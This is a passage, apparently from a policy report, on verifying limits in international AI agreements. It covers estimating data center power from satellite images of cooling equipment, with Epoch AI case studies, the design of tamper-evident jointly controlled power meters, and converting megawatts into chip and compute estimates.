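Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. In other cases, it compared the model's results with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggested that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. If the model gives 100 MW, the actual value should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

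The 77–118% range probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Product specifications suggest that a unit's actual capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large.

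The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* estimated Colossus 1's power at roughly 200–500 MW from its cooling equipment. The published figure was 300 MW. The study got closer by comparing the size of a new substation with that of one the Memphis utility had labeled as 150 MW. But the utility had already announced another 150 MW for the site, so this was not a blind test.

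Errors of this size matter a lot near a treaty limit. If an agreement capped a site at 100 MW of IT power, an estimate of 130 MW would not be good evidence of a breach. An estimate of 200 MW would be much stronger evidence, because even if it were too high by a factor of 1.4, the site would still be using 143 MW.

### Google Omaha: a check against a permit

Epoch AI's published example of a check is a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

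144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the comparison tests only the first step of the method, estimating how much heat the towers can remove. The next step, getting from that heat to IT power, is harder to follow. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power at 79 MW per building and 237 MW for all three. If the 210.5 MW refers to a single building, its towers could remove 2.7 times the heat its IT equipment produces. If it refers to all three, the towers could not remove all the heat at full load.

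A state notice supports the second reading. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed to let Westwood Solutions build 24 cooling towers with two cells each. 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha* reported that Westwood represents Google in Omaha, so the permitted water flow may well cover the whole campus. Either way, the close match is good evidence for the model of the towers but weak evidence for the building's IT power.

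### Stargate Abilene: six sources compared

Epoch AI is more confident about a site when it has several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, it has six sources on power capacity, some direct reports and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates of total facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building. After comparing them, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, of which about 103 MW is IT power.

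In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six of the eight buildings had been delivered to the customer and represented 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the expected IT power for all eight buildings from 843 MW to 824 MW, a change of just 2%. The earlier estimate was impressively close, but it doesn't test satellite images alone, because Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building.

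Epoch AI was much less accurate about when the buildings would start operating. It estimated that Abilene would reach 600 MW of total facility power on April 1. Three weeks after that date, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operating, or about 300 MW for the whole facility. Epoch AI moved the 600 MW date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above on March 24, and the main visible difference from the first two was that fewer cars were parked beside them. For several weeks, a verifier using the April 1 date would have overestimated the operating capacity by a factor of two.

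### Microsoft Fairwater: the wrong kind of fan

Epoch AI's largest acknowledged error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. It applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where the equipment turned out to be air-cooled, and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

From above, Fairwater's cooling system can look like a set of cooling towers because both have rows of very large fans. But a cooling tower removes much more heat per fan because it evaporates water, while Fairwater pumps its hot water through closed pipes and blows air over them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reported that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across. At 1.5 GW, each fan would have to serve 8.7 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 MW per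 fan.

Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies, which would bring the building's total power to 443 MW. Lockwood links the site to a project reported at 450 MW, which is very close. The original 1.5 GW estimate was therefore three to four times too high, depending on whether it referred to IT power or to the whole facility.

Epoch AI rejected the 1.5 GW figure, but its published estimate was still high. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025), it projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, around a gigawatt each, and warned that the figures were more speculative than usual. The current estimate for the first building is less than half the projected figure per building.

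Grid records would not have exposed the mistake. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026. An analyst could easily have taken this as confirmation of the 1.5 GW, but MISO's figure was the planned capacity of a larger development, and the two numbers were close only by coincidence.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI has also applied the method in China, where the documents are harder to get. Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones, West, South and North, each with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how the cooling equipment distinguishes the likely AI buildings from the others.

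In Cottier and Bye's image, one of the two North zone buildings has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. The South zone buildings have many more units. AI servers can use over ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The cooling equipment on the four remaining finished buildings, two each in the West and South zones, could support 286 MW of IT power.

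Epoch AI doesn't assume that the buildings are full. It multiplies their capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, about 76%:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Each building's estimate applies from the date when there were signs that it was operating. The differences between the running totals in Epoch AI's timeline give each building's share.

| Building | Operating from | IT power added | Running total | Main evidence |
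|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 42 MW | Moving fans, later water vapor |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 87 MW | Moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 170 MW | Moving fans |
| 2 (West) | Late December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW | 216 MW | Official completion notice |

Moving fans can be detected in satellite images because a satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments. A turning blade is in a new position each time, which leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign that the equipment is on. Both are better evidence that a facility is running than a finished exterior, but a fan would also turn during testing or when only a few racks were in use.

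The 76% is the weakest number in the calculation because it is an average for the whole area, which contains other data centers. Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If all their racks were in use, the three operating buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170 MW. A verifier who wanted an upper bound would have to use the 224 MW figure.

The start dates are also uncertain. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data had Horinger at 150 MW in February 2026. Epoch AI has since changed its estimate of when buildings started, and the current timeline gives only 42 MW for early March, partly because a crane still stood over Building 4 and there was no vapor above its towers.

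Estimating the average draw from 170 MW of IT power requires two more assumptions. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the three buildings would need up to 238 MW in total. If they averaged 60–80% of that, Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, they would draw between 143 and 190 MW. Inner Mongolia Power's revenue meters could measure the draw directly, without any of these assumptions.

Chinese project papers can sometimes provide a check on outside estimates. Epoch AI lists an Envision data center in Ulanqab, apparently the computing park described earlier, as operating since November 1 with 118 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would draw 165 MW, close to the 160 MW planned for 2026 in the project papers. But the match would be weak evidence if Epoch AI based its estimate on the same papers.

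### Draw over time

Outside estimates are weakest on how much power a site uses from day to day. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, taken during a project that began in October 2023, while a revenue meter that records every 15 minutes produces more than 35,000 readings a year.

Analysts can sometimes roughly estimate the load at the time an image was taken. At one site with two buildings in operation and 158 MW of IT power, Epoch AI saw vapor rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each building and concluded that they were running close to full capacity. This is a reasonable guess, but visible vapor also depends on the weather. A plume is easy to see in cold, damp air, while a busy tower may show none on a hot, dry day. An image also doesn't show how fast the fans are turning.

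Thermal images could help, because the heat leaving a site is nearly equal to the power it draws. On March 30, 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether such images can reveal the heat from roofs, chillers and substations. An analyst estimating megawatts from these images would have to account for wind, air temperature and the amount of heat that leaves as water vapor.

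Satellites are much better at following construction. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing. The steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the foundations, which may allow an estimate of how many rows of racks the building will hold.

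### Buildings the method misses

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center building, whose cooling system is hard to analyze from above. For such buildings, an analyst has to rely on permits, company statements, substations or backup generators. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as AI servers use more power in the same space. A state that wanted to hide a site's capacity could still accept the extra cost of using a similar design or putting its chillers inside a building.

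Cooling equipment also doesn't directly show what a building is for. Epoch AI counted five ordinary data centers and a large tent at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as AI facilities. It removed them after an industry expert familiar with the project explained that Meta had converted different buildings for AI chips. The correction relied on the expert rather than new satellite images, and an analyst studying a secret site in another country might have no such expert to ask.

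Small sites are even harder to identify because they may occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The Federation of American Scientists considers images poorly suited to finding even large data centers when the analyst doesn't know where to look. Recent high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so searching a whole country with them would be expensive.

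These gaps add up in national totals. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count of more than 1,000 facilities, which their company SemiAnalysis sells, comes to over 24 GW. China's official figure for internet data services implies an average draw of 13.3 GW, about 55% of that capacity. That ratio is plausible, but the official series leaves out some data centers, and a hidden gigawatt would change the ratio by only about two percentage points.

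## Tamper-resistant meters installed under an agreement

Estimates from satellite images can be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, while an ordinary revenue meter is accurate to within 0.5%. Two states that wanted readings this accurate from each other's data centers could agree to install meters that neither side controls alone. Manufacturers already sell equipment that measures power accurately enough, but it is hard to get the verifier to believe the readings and the host state to accept the device.

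### What the proposals specify

Most published proposals call for power readings without saying what device would take them. Wasil and colleagues, for example, suggest that a verifier could measure grid activity with its own devices, which they do not describe, and use the energy a site receives to estimate roughly how many computing operations it performs. They expect such coarse readings to reveal only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were too high.

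Scher and Thiergart propose "power accounting", in which inspectors would calculate how much power a site's chips should use and compare that with the site's actual draw. They estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 MW, so if a site declared that many and drew 180 MW, 50 MW would be unexplained. They warn that the comparison becomes difficult if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. They also suggest sensors that record chip activity, including power draw, and estimate that these would take one to three years to develop and install. They give no design for the sensors or for a site meter.

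The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which supplied the 16-chip threshold in Parshall's study, lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the methods inspectors may use at declared sites (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The draft does not specify a meter, and a technical body would choose and update the methods.

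Two surveys from 2026 show that the idea is common, but neither contains a meter design. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared include measurements by devices outside the chips, and they leave the details to those proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for coarse use because data centers already meter their power. It also notes that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) proposes a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that would use data from power grids, under a new inspectorate modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

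Baker and colleagues provide the most detail. They describe three places to measure: the whole site, the units that distribute power to each server, and the individual chips. They also discuss how to protect the devices, who should vet them and how inspectors should collect the data. But they say researchers still have to design the sensors or find suitable ones on sale.

Studies of what power readings reveal about computing usually assume that the meter works. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes an error-free meter whose readings nobody can forge, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) assumes a meter outside the operator's control. An agreement would have to ensure that the installed meters meet these assumptions.

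### Where the meters go

Because a site may also generate or store power, inspectors need a meter on every grid feed, generator and large battery. They can then use an energy balance to find its whole draw:

site draw = grid import − grid export + generation − net battery charging

Suppose a site imports 150 MW, generates 270 MW with its own gas turbines and charges a battery at 20 MW:

150 − 0 + 270 − 20 = 400 MW

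The substation meter alone would show 150 MW, less than two-fifths of the draw. Its reading could also vary widely while the site's computers kept drawing the same power.

| Situation | Grid import | Grid export | Generation | Net battery charging | Site draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 150 MW | 0 | 270 MW | 20 MW | 400 MW |
| Battery discharging | 110 MW | 0 | 270 MW | −20 MW | 400 MW |
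| More turbines running | 0 | 50 MW | 450 MW | 0 | 400 MW |

The two sides would have to agree on some definitions before installing meters. For example, they would need to decide whether "generation" includes the power a gas plant uses to run its own pumps and fans, which is a few percent of its output. At 2%, this would be 5.4 MW of the 270 MW. The small batteries in the server halls could stay inside the boundary because they hold only a few minutes' supply. Backup generators would need meters, even though those meters would read zero for most of the year, because an operator could otherwise run the generators for longer than it declared.

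The meters' clocks also have to agree. Suppose the battery switches from charging at 20 MW to discharging at 20 MW, but its meter's clock is one 15-minute interval behind. The grid meter will show the lower import of 110 MW while the battery's record still shows 20 MW of charging. The balance will come to 360 MW, which is 40 MW too low. An inspector who did not notice the clock error might suspect a breach at a compliant site or miss a real one at another site.

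A second set of meters inside the buildings would provide another check, because the power reaching the server halls, plus cooling, lighting and losses, should add up to the site's total draw. These readings would also give the site's PUE.

More detailed measurements require far more equipment. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the design of the servers. If the 400 MW site held only eight-chip H100 servers and used 1.6 kW per chip, including cooling, it would have about 250,000 chips in 31,000 servers. Metering each server would mean building, vetting and inspecting 31,000 devices. Scher and Thiergart expect that manufacturing sensors for all the world's AI chips could take from many months to a couple of years. It seems more practical to start with site meters and add hall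 meters where the two sides can accept them.

### How much power the error could hide

On a site drawing 500 MW, a revenue meter with an error of 0.2% would be off by 1 MW. That is enough to power about 600 H100 chips at 1.6 kW each, roughly Parshall's figure with cooling included, or about 770 at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kW.

The meter is only one source of error. It cannot connect directly to a high-voltage line, so it measures the output of two sensors, a voltage transformer and a current transformer, which scale the line's voltage and current down to safe levels. If each of these also has an error of up to 0.2%, as the metering transformers at the Datong substation do, the worst case is that all three errors point the same way:

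0.2% + 0.2% + 0.2% = 0.6%, or 3 MW

If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and engineers would normally combine them like this:

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.35%, or 1.7 MW

These correspond to about 1,900 and 1,100 chips. Separate meters on the grid feeds, turbines and battery would each add an error of this kind, though at a large site with several independent meters the errors would partly cancel.

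Measuring for longer does not remove all of this error. Kimpson and colleagues reasonably leave out measurement noise because random errors average out over time, but a consistent bias remains. At 500 MW, a meter that always reads 0.2% low would miss nearly 9 GWh over a year.

These are large amounts of computing by the standards of the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, their limit for a training run. At the same rate, 600 chips would reach it in about 20 days. A site meter could therefore meet its specification and still miss an illegal training run at a 500 MW site. It would be much better at detecting an undeclared 50 MW hall, and inspectors could look for smaller additions by counting chips.

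Meters are most useful when the permitted draw is close to zero. The draft agreement would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would have to keep confirming that the chips stayed off. If the 400 MW site shut down, it might draw only 4 MW for pumps, lighting and security. A current transformer of the Chinese substation's class may have an error of 0.75% when it carries 1% of its rated current. At 4 MW, that error would be 30 kW, about the power that 19 chips use. Ordinary changes in the remaining load would probably be larger than this, but inspectors would not have to work out what any chips were computing.

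### Seals and sealed enclosures

These error figures describe a meter that nobody has interfered with. Under an agreement, each general type of failure needs its own safeguard.

| Type of failure | Main safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens or replaces the equipment | Seals, enclosures and cameras | Inspectors may find out weeks later |
| Someone changes the readings afterward | Digital signatures | The original measurement may be wrong |
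| The supplier builds a dishonest device | Joint design and random dismantling | Some changes inside a chip are hard to find |
| The equipment loses accuracy | Calibration | Errors can grow between tests |
| Power bypasses the meters | Inspection of the wiring | Builders may add a cable after the visit |

A seal must be hard to remove and replace without leaving a trace, but it does not have to be strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures showing that the agency has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities and collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. One traditional seal is a metal cap with unique marks on the inside. Technicians photograph the marks before an inspector attaches the cap, then compare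 them with the photographs when the cap is returned.

The enclosure should cover the power meter, its sensors and the cables between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard for governing AI hardware is tamper-evident equipment, like the IAEA's, rather than absolute protection against tampering. This makes sense for meters. A rival state with unlimited physical access could probably open any enclosure, but it would have to do so without leaving a trace, and then hope that inspectors did not choose that enclosure for a closer look.

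The inspectors could check every seal at a site with a handful of meters. With a meter on each of 31,000 servers, they would have to take a sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of the meters, the chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize tampering when they see it. They would also need to distinguish violations from accidents, since builders and maintenance staff can break seals unintentionally. An agreement could require the operator to report a broken seal within a day and treat failure to report it as a breach in itself.

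### Signed readings

A digital signature protects a reading after the meter has taken it. The meter holds a secret key, a long number that should never leave the device, and uses it to compute a code for each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but producing it requires the secret key. If somebody changes 400 MW to 350 MW, the code will no longer match. Each signed record should also contain the time, the meter's serial number and a running count, so that a deleted record leaves a gap in the count.

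*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes a related method for smart meters with little computing power. A protected part of the processor turns each reading into a hash, a short string of digits that changes if the reading changes. The meter combines these hashes in pairs, then repeats the process with the results until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any reading would change the root. To check the meter, the other party sends a new random number, and the meter answers with a code based on the root, the random number and a secret key. Because the random number is different each time, an old answer cannot be reused.

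The type of code in that method requires the meter and the checker to share a secret key. This is fine for a utility checking its own meters, but between rival states it would let the verifier forge a reading and accuse the host state of a breach. With a public-key signature, the verifier can check readings but cannot forge them, and it can show the evidence to other governments.

Signatures are only as trustworthy as the chip that holds the key. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security chip they had obtained. A meter has an advantage over an AI chip because it can be slow and simple, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not rely on seals or signing keys as the only defense against tampering.

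### Joint custody and calibration

Under joint custody, neither side can access the equipment alone. Each state can put its own seal on the enclosure, and inspectors from both can be present whenever a technician opens it. Argentina and Brazil, which once had competing nuclear programs, have inspected each other's facilities through a joint agency since the early 1990s. That agency and the IAEA share some of their equipment.

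The two sides could also install separate meters and sensors on the same line. If each set were accurate to within 0.6%, their readings of a 150 MW feed should never differ by more than 1.8 MW. A larger difference would show that at least one set was faulty, without showing which. The utility's revenue meter could provide a third reading, although in China it would belong to the host state.

Calibration deals with honest errors, which could otherwise lead to false accusations. Technicians can connect a portable reference meter to the same sensors and compare the results. From time to time, each side could also choose a few meters at random and test them in its own laboratory. The sensors are harder to test because the operator usually has to take the line out of service. A site with two feeds could test the sensors on one feed at a time, as long as the other feed and the turbines could carry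 the load.

Even a well-kept meter will fail sometimes, so the agreement needs a rule for missing data. One option would be to assume that the site drew its full capacity while the meter was out, which would give the operator a good reason to repair it quickly. This rule might be too harsh if the verifier's equipment caused the failure. Both sides could then use the utility's readings instead.

### Inspecting the wiring

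Even perfect meters would undercount a site's power use if some of the power bypassed them. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They suggest comparing the metered draw with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat emissions. If a site reported 100 MW but constantly used enough cooling for 400 MW, its operator would need a very good explanation.

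Inspectors would probably begin with the operator's electrical diagram, which shows how every feed, transformer and generator connects to the server halls. They could then follow the cables to check that each source on the diagram has a meter and that there are no other sources. This is easiest during construction, before builders cover trenches and close walls. The IAEA publishes guidelines on designing nuclear facilities that are easier and cheaper to inspect. Similar guidelines for AI data centers might call for a small number of feeds, visible cable routes and all the generators in one place.

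The first inspection would soon be out of date unless someone watched for changes. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, mainly to prevent operators from moving chips. This monitoring would also detect new transformers, large batteries and turbines, such as the trailer-mounted ones at xAI's sites.

One precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile factories around the clock, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of those vehicles. They could not enter the factories. Inspectors at a data center would need to go inside at least once, because they could not confirm from outside the gate how the meters were connected.

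Inspectors could also stay at the site. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Doing something similar at the largest data centers would be much less of a burden than at thousands of small ones, where occasional unannounced visits would be more realistic.

### Who builds the meter

A verifier would distrust a meter built by the host state because it might report too little power use. The host state would worry that a rival could use a meter from the verifier to spy on an important data center or damage it. Buying the meter from a neutral country would help only if both sides trusted that country's companies and intelligence services.

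Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and vet it together. The host state could watch the factory, scan the finished meters and take some apart. The verifier could rely on suppliers it trusts and later inspect a sample of the installed meters.

Random selection makes this more effective. Suppose the verifier delivers ten identical meters, and the host state chooses five at random to dismantle and lets the inspectors install the other five. If the verifier had hidden a transmitter in one meter, the host state would have a 50% chance of dismantling that meter. If three of the ten contained transmitters, it would have a 92% chance of dismantling at least one of them. The dismantled meters could not go into service afterward, because the verifier would no longer trust them.

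Using ordinary commercial meters would make it easier to get meters that both sides trust. A manufacturer that produces thousands of meters for utilities does not know which ones will end up in a data center under an agreement, so the two sides could pick theirs at random from a warehouse. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* favors off-the-shelf parts for its broader monitoring system. However, commercial meters often have features an agreement does not need, such as a wireless connection.

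The meter should also have no way to cut off the power. Many household smart meters contain a remote shutoff switch, and some proposals for AI agreements include ways to disable chips remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with equipment that is used for both verification and enforcement. A host state would have far more reason to reject a meter if a rival could use it to shut down a 400 MW data center.

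### Protecting commercial and military secrets

Companies already keep their planned loads secret, and frequent power readings would reveal more, such as how busy the chips are and when an important project starts. Military planners would have similar concerns, because a sudden rise in computing at a defense site could warn a rival of an operation. How detailed the readings are should therefore depend on what they are meant to check.

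A verifier needs one total per site to check a yearly energy limit. A limit on peak draw might require 15-minute readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes 20 readings per second for its main analysis, or 18,000 every 15 minutes. Readings that frequent might help identify what a site is computing, but a host state would find them much harder to accept for the same reason.

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the meters off the internet. This would make it hard for the devices to send data to the verifier and would prevent the verifier from sending a command to many of them at once. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the supervision of the owner's staff, as they do at nuclear facilities. However, a breach that began just after a visit could go undetected until the next one.

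If both sides wanted faster reports, the meter could send signed, unencrypted data. The host state could then read every message before it left the country and confirm that it contained only the agreed figures. American engineers worked on this problem during the Cold War while designing unattended seismic stations to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The United States needed proof that the data were genuine, and the Soviet Union would have wanted to know what the stations were transmitting.

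The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) also required the two sides to share nearly all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues note that each side had to provide the playback equipment and explain the data format, because the recordings would otherwise have been of little use. An agreement on power meters would need to specify its data format just as clearly.

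A host state could commit to detailed readings without handing them all over. The meter could combine a year of 15-minute readings into a single root hash and give the verifier only that hash and the yearly total. If the verifier later asked to see particular readings, the host state would reveal each one along with 16 other hashes to prove that it belonged to the original set. The meter would have to attach a random number to every reading before hashing it, or the verifier could discover the hidden readings by trying all the plausible values.

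Military sites may need different rules. The draft agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. The generators and meters could be placed outside the secure area, with a single cable route leading in. Inspectors could examine everything up to the inner fence and watch the gate for deliveries of fuel and generators. They would have less assurance than at a commercial site, but the host state would not have to show them its server halls.

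Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, raised the same conflict because the design of the machines is secret. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate, that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice. Limits on where the inspectors could go and what they could look at protected the design. The inspectors could do their job, which was to establish that the plant was not making weapons-grade uranium, without learning how to build a centrifuge.

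### Power use as a sign of uranium enrichment

The history of uranium enrichment also shows how a good power signal can become weaker. When the CIA estimated that the Soviet plant at Verkh Neyvinsk drew 1,000 MW, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that each separated the two main types of uranium atom only slightly. The process needed around 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment.

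A modern centrifuge plant needs about 50 kWh for the same work. It could match the output of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant with about 21 MW, which would be far less noticeable on a regional grid. Enriching enough uranium for one nuclear weapon takes very roughly 5,000 separative work units. Doing that work over a year would take an average of 1.4 MW with gaseous diffusion but only about 29 kW with centrifuges, little more than Parshall's 16-chip site uses.

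The Soviet Union began operating centrifuges on an industrial scale at Verkh Neyvinsk itself in the early 1960s, only a few years after the CIA's estimate. An analyst who kept using the old ratio of power to output would have badly underestimated what the centrifuges could produce. At centrifuge plants today, IAEA inspectors concentrate on the uranium. They weigh containers, take samples and look for traces of highly enriched material. The equivalent for AI would be the chip tracking that Scher and Thiergart prefer.

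Computing is also becoming more efficient, but more gradually. Scher and Thiergart cite 1.6-fold yearly growth in computing per watt, and at that rate a 50-fold improvement would take a little over eight years. Chip makers publish the performance and power use of their products, so inspectors can adjust. But a state that secretly developed a much more efficient chip would have the same advantage as the early centrifuge builders.

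The Uppsala proposal warns that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures. A power meter could stay in place through several generations of chips, but a limit written in megawatts would quickly become too generous. If a site always had the newest chips, its power limit would have to fall by more than a third every year to hold its computing power constant.

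## What a power reading reveals about the computing inside

With a trusted meter, a verifier can measure how many megawatts a site draws. But an agreement would limit computing, so the verifier still has to work out how many chips that power could run and what they might be doing.

### From megawatts to chips

To convert power into chips, an analyst takes off the overhead in stages, following the path of the electricity. Suppose the example data center peaks at 90 MW and uses Nvidia's GB200 servers, whose AI chips draw up to 1,200 watts each. With Epoch AI's ratios for peak operation, the calculation is:

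90 MW ÷ 1.4 for cooling and other overhead ≈ 64.3 MW of IT power

64.3 MW ÷ 1.14 for network and other IT equipment ≈ 56.4 MW for AI servers

56.4 MW ÷ 1.53 for the other parts of each server ≈ 36.9 MW for AI chips

36.9 MW ÷ 1,200 watts ≈ 30,700 chips

Each chip therefore accounts for about 2.9 kW at the site's meter. Epoch AI counts 110,000 of these chips as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each, so the site would have roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. If it used H100 servers instead, at 10.2 kW for eight chips, the same 90 MW would run only about 44,000 H100s. A verifier who did not know the type of chip could misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of 1.8, even with a perfect meter.

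Other inputs matter less. With Epoch AI's lower peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies, the site would have about 35,800 of the newer chips instead of 30,700. The calculation should also start from peak draw, because average draw can undercount chips that are sometimes idle. The site's average of 70 MW, with its yearly PUE of 1.3, gives 25,700 chips if they all ran at full power all year, but the site could easily contain more.

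*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta data center with a 150 MW budget for IT equipment. For that budget, Epoch AI's ratios give about 72,000 chips at 1,200 watts each, close to the 74,000 that Meta calculated for the same setting. But Meta capped each chip at 960 watts, which made room for 86,000 chips in its plan, and it installed around 83,000. An analyst who assumed full power would have undercounted the installed chips by about 11,000.

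Meta used the cap because a chip's performance falls more slowly than its power use. In its simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts cut each chip's power use by 17% but its performance by only 5%. Meta expected about 11% more computing from the whole site at 960 watts per chip than at 1,200. After testing the finished racks, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by another 2–3%. Operators can change such settings without installing anything, so a site's computing per megawatt can change without any visible change to the building.

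### Computing per megawatt

Differences between chips have a much larger effect than these settings. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of computing divided by its estimates of IT power for three operating sites.

| Site | Date of estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | November 6, 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 170 MW | about 480 |
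| Google Omaha | September 3, 2026 | Four types of Google TPU | 199,000 | 237 MW | about 840 |
| Colossus 2 | August 12, 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | about 1,180 |

Colossus 2 has about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger. According to Epoch AI, Horinger has about 112,000 chips, which works out at 1.5 kW of IT power and 0.7 H100-equivalents per chip. Each chip at Colossus 2 uses 2.2 kW, 1.4 times as much, but provides 2.5 H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as much.

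Equal limits on power can allow very unequal amounts of computing. If an agreement limited two states to 500 MW of IT power each, a state with Horinger's mix of chips could run about 238,000 H100-equivalents, while a state with Colossus 2's mix could run about 588,000. To allow both states 500,000 H100-equivalents, the agreement would have to give the first about 1,050 MW and the second about 425 MW.

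Under a limit on total facility power, differences in cooling would also matter. With a peak PUE of 1.2 at Google's Omaha site and 1.4 at Huawei's Horinger site, Omaha would have about 700 H100-equivalents per megawatt of facility power, and Horinger would have 340. The gap would grow from a factor of 1.8 to 2.1.

The ratio can also change a lot within one campus. Epoch AI gives each of Google's three Omaha buildings 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in April 2024, has about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The second has 48,000, and the third, which probably opened this June, has 111,000. Epoch AI expects two more buildings to bring the campus to 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. A power limit based on the first building's ratio would then allow more than four times as much computing as intended.

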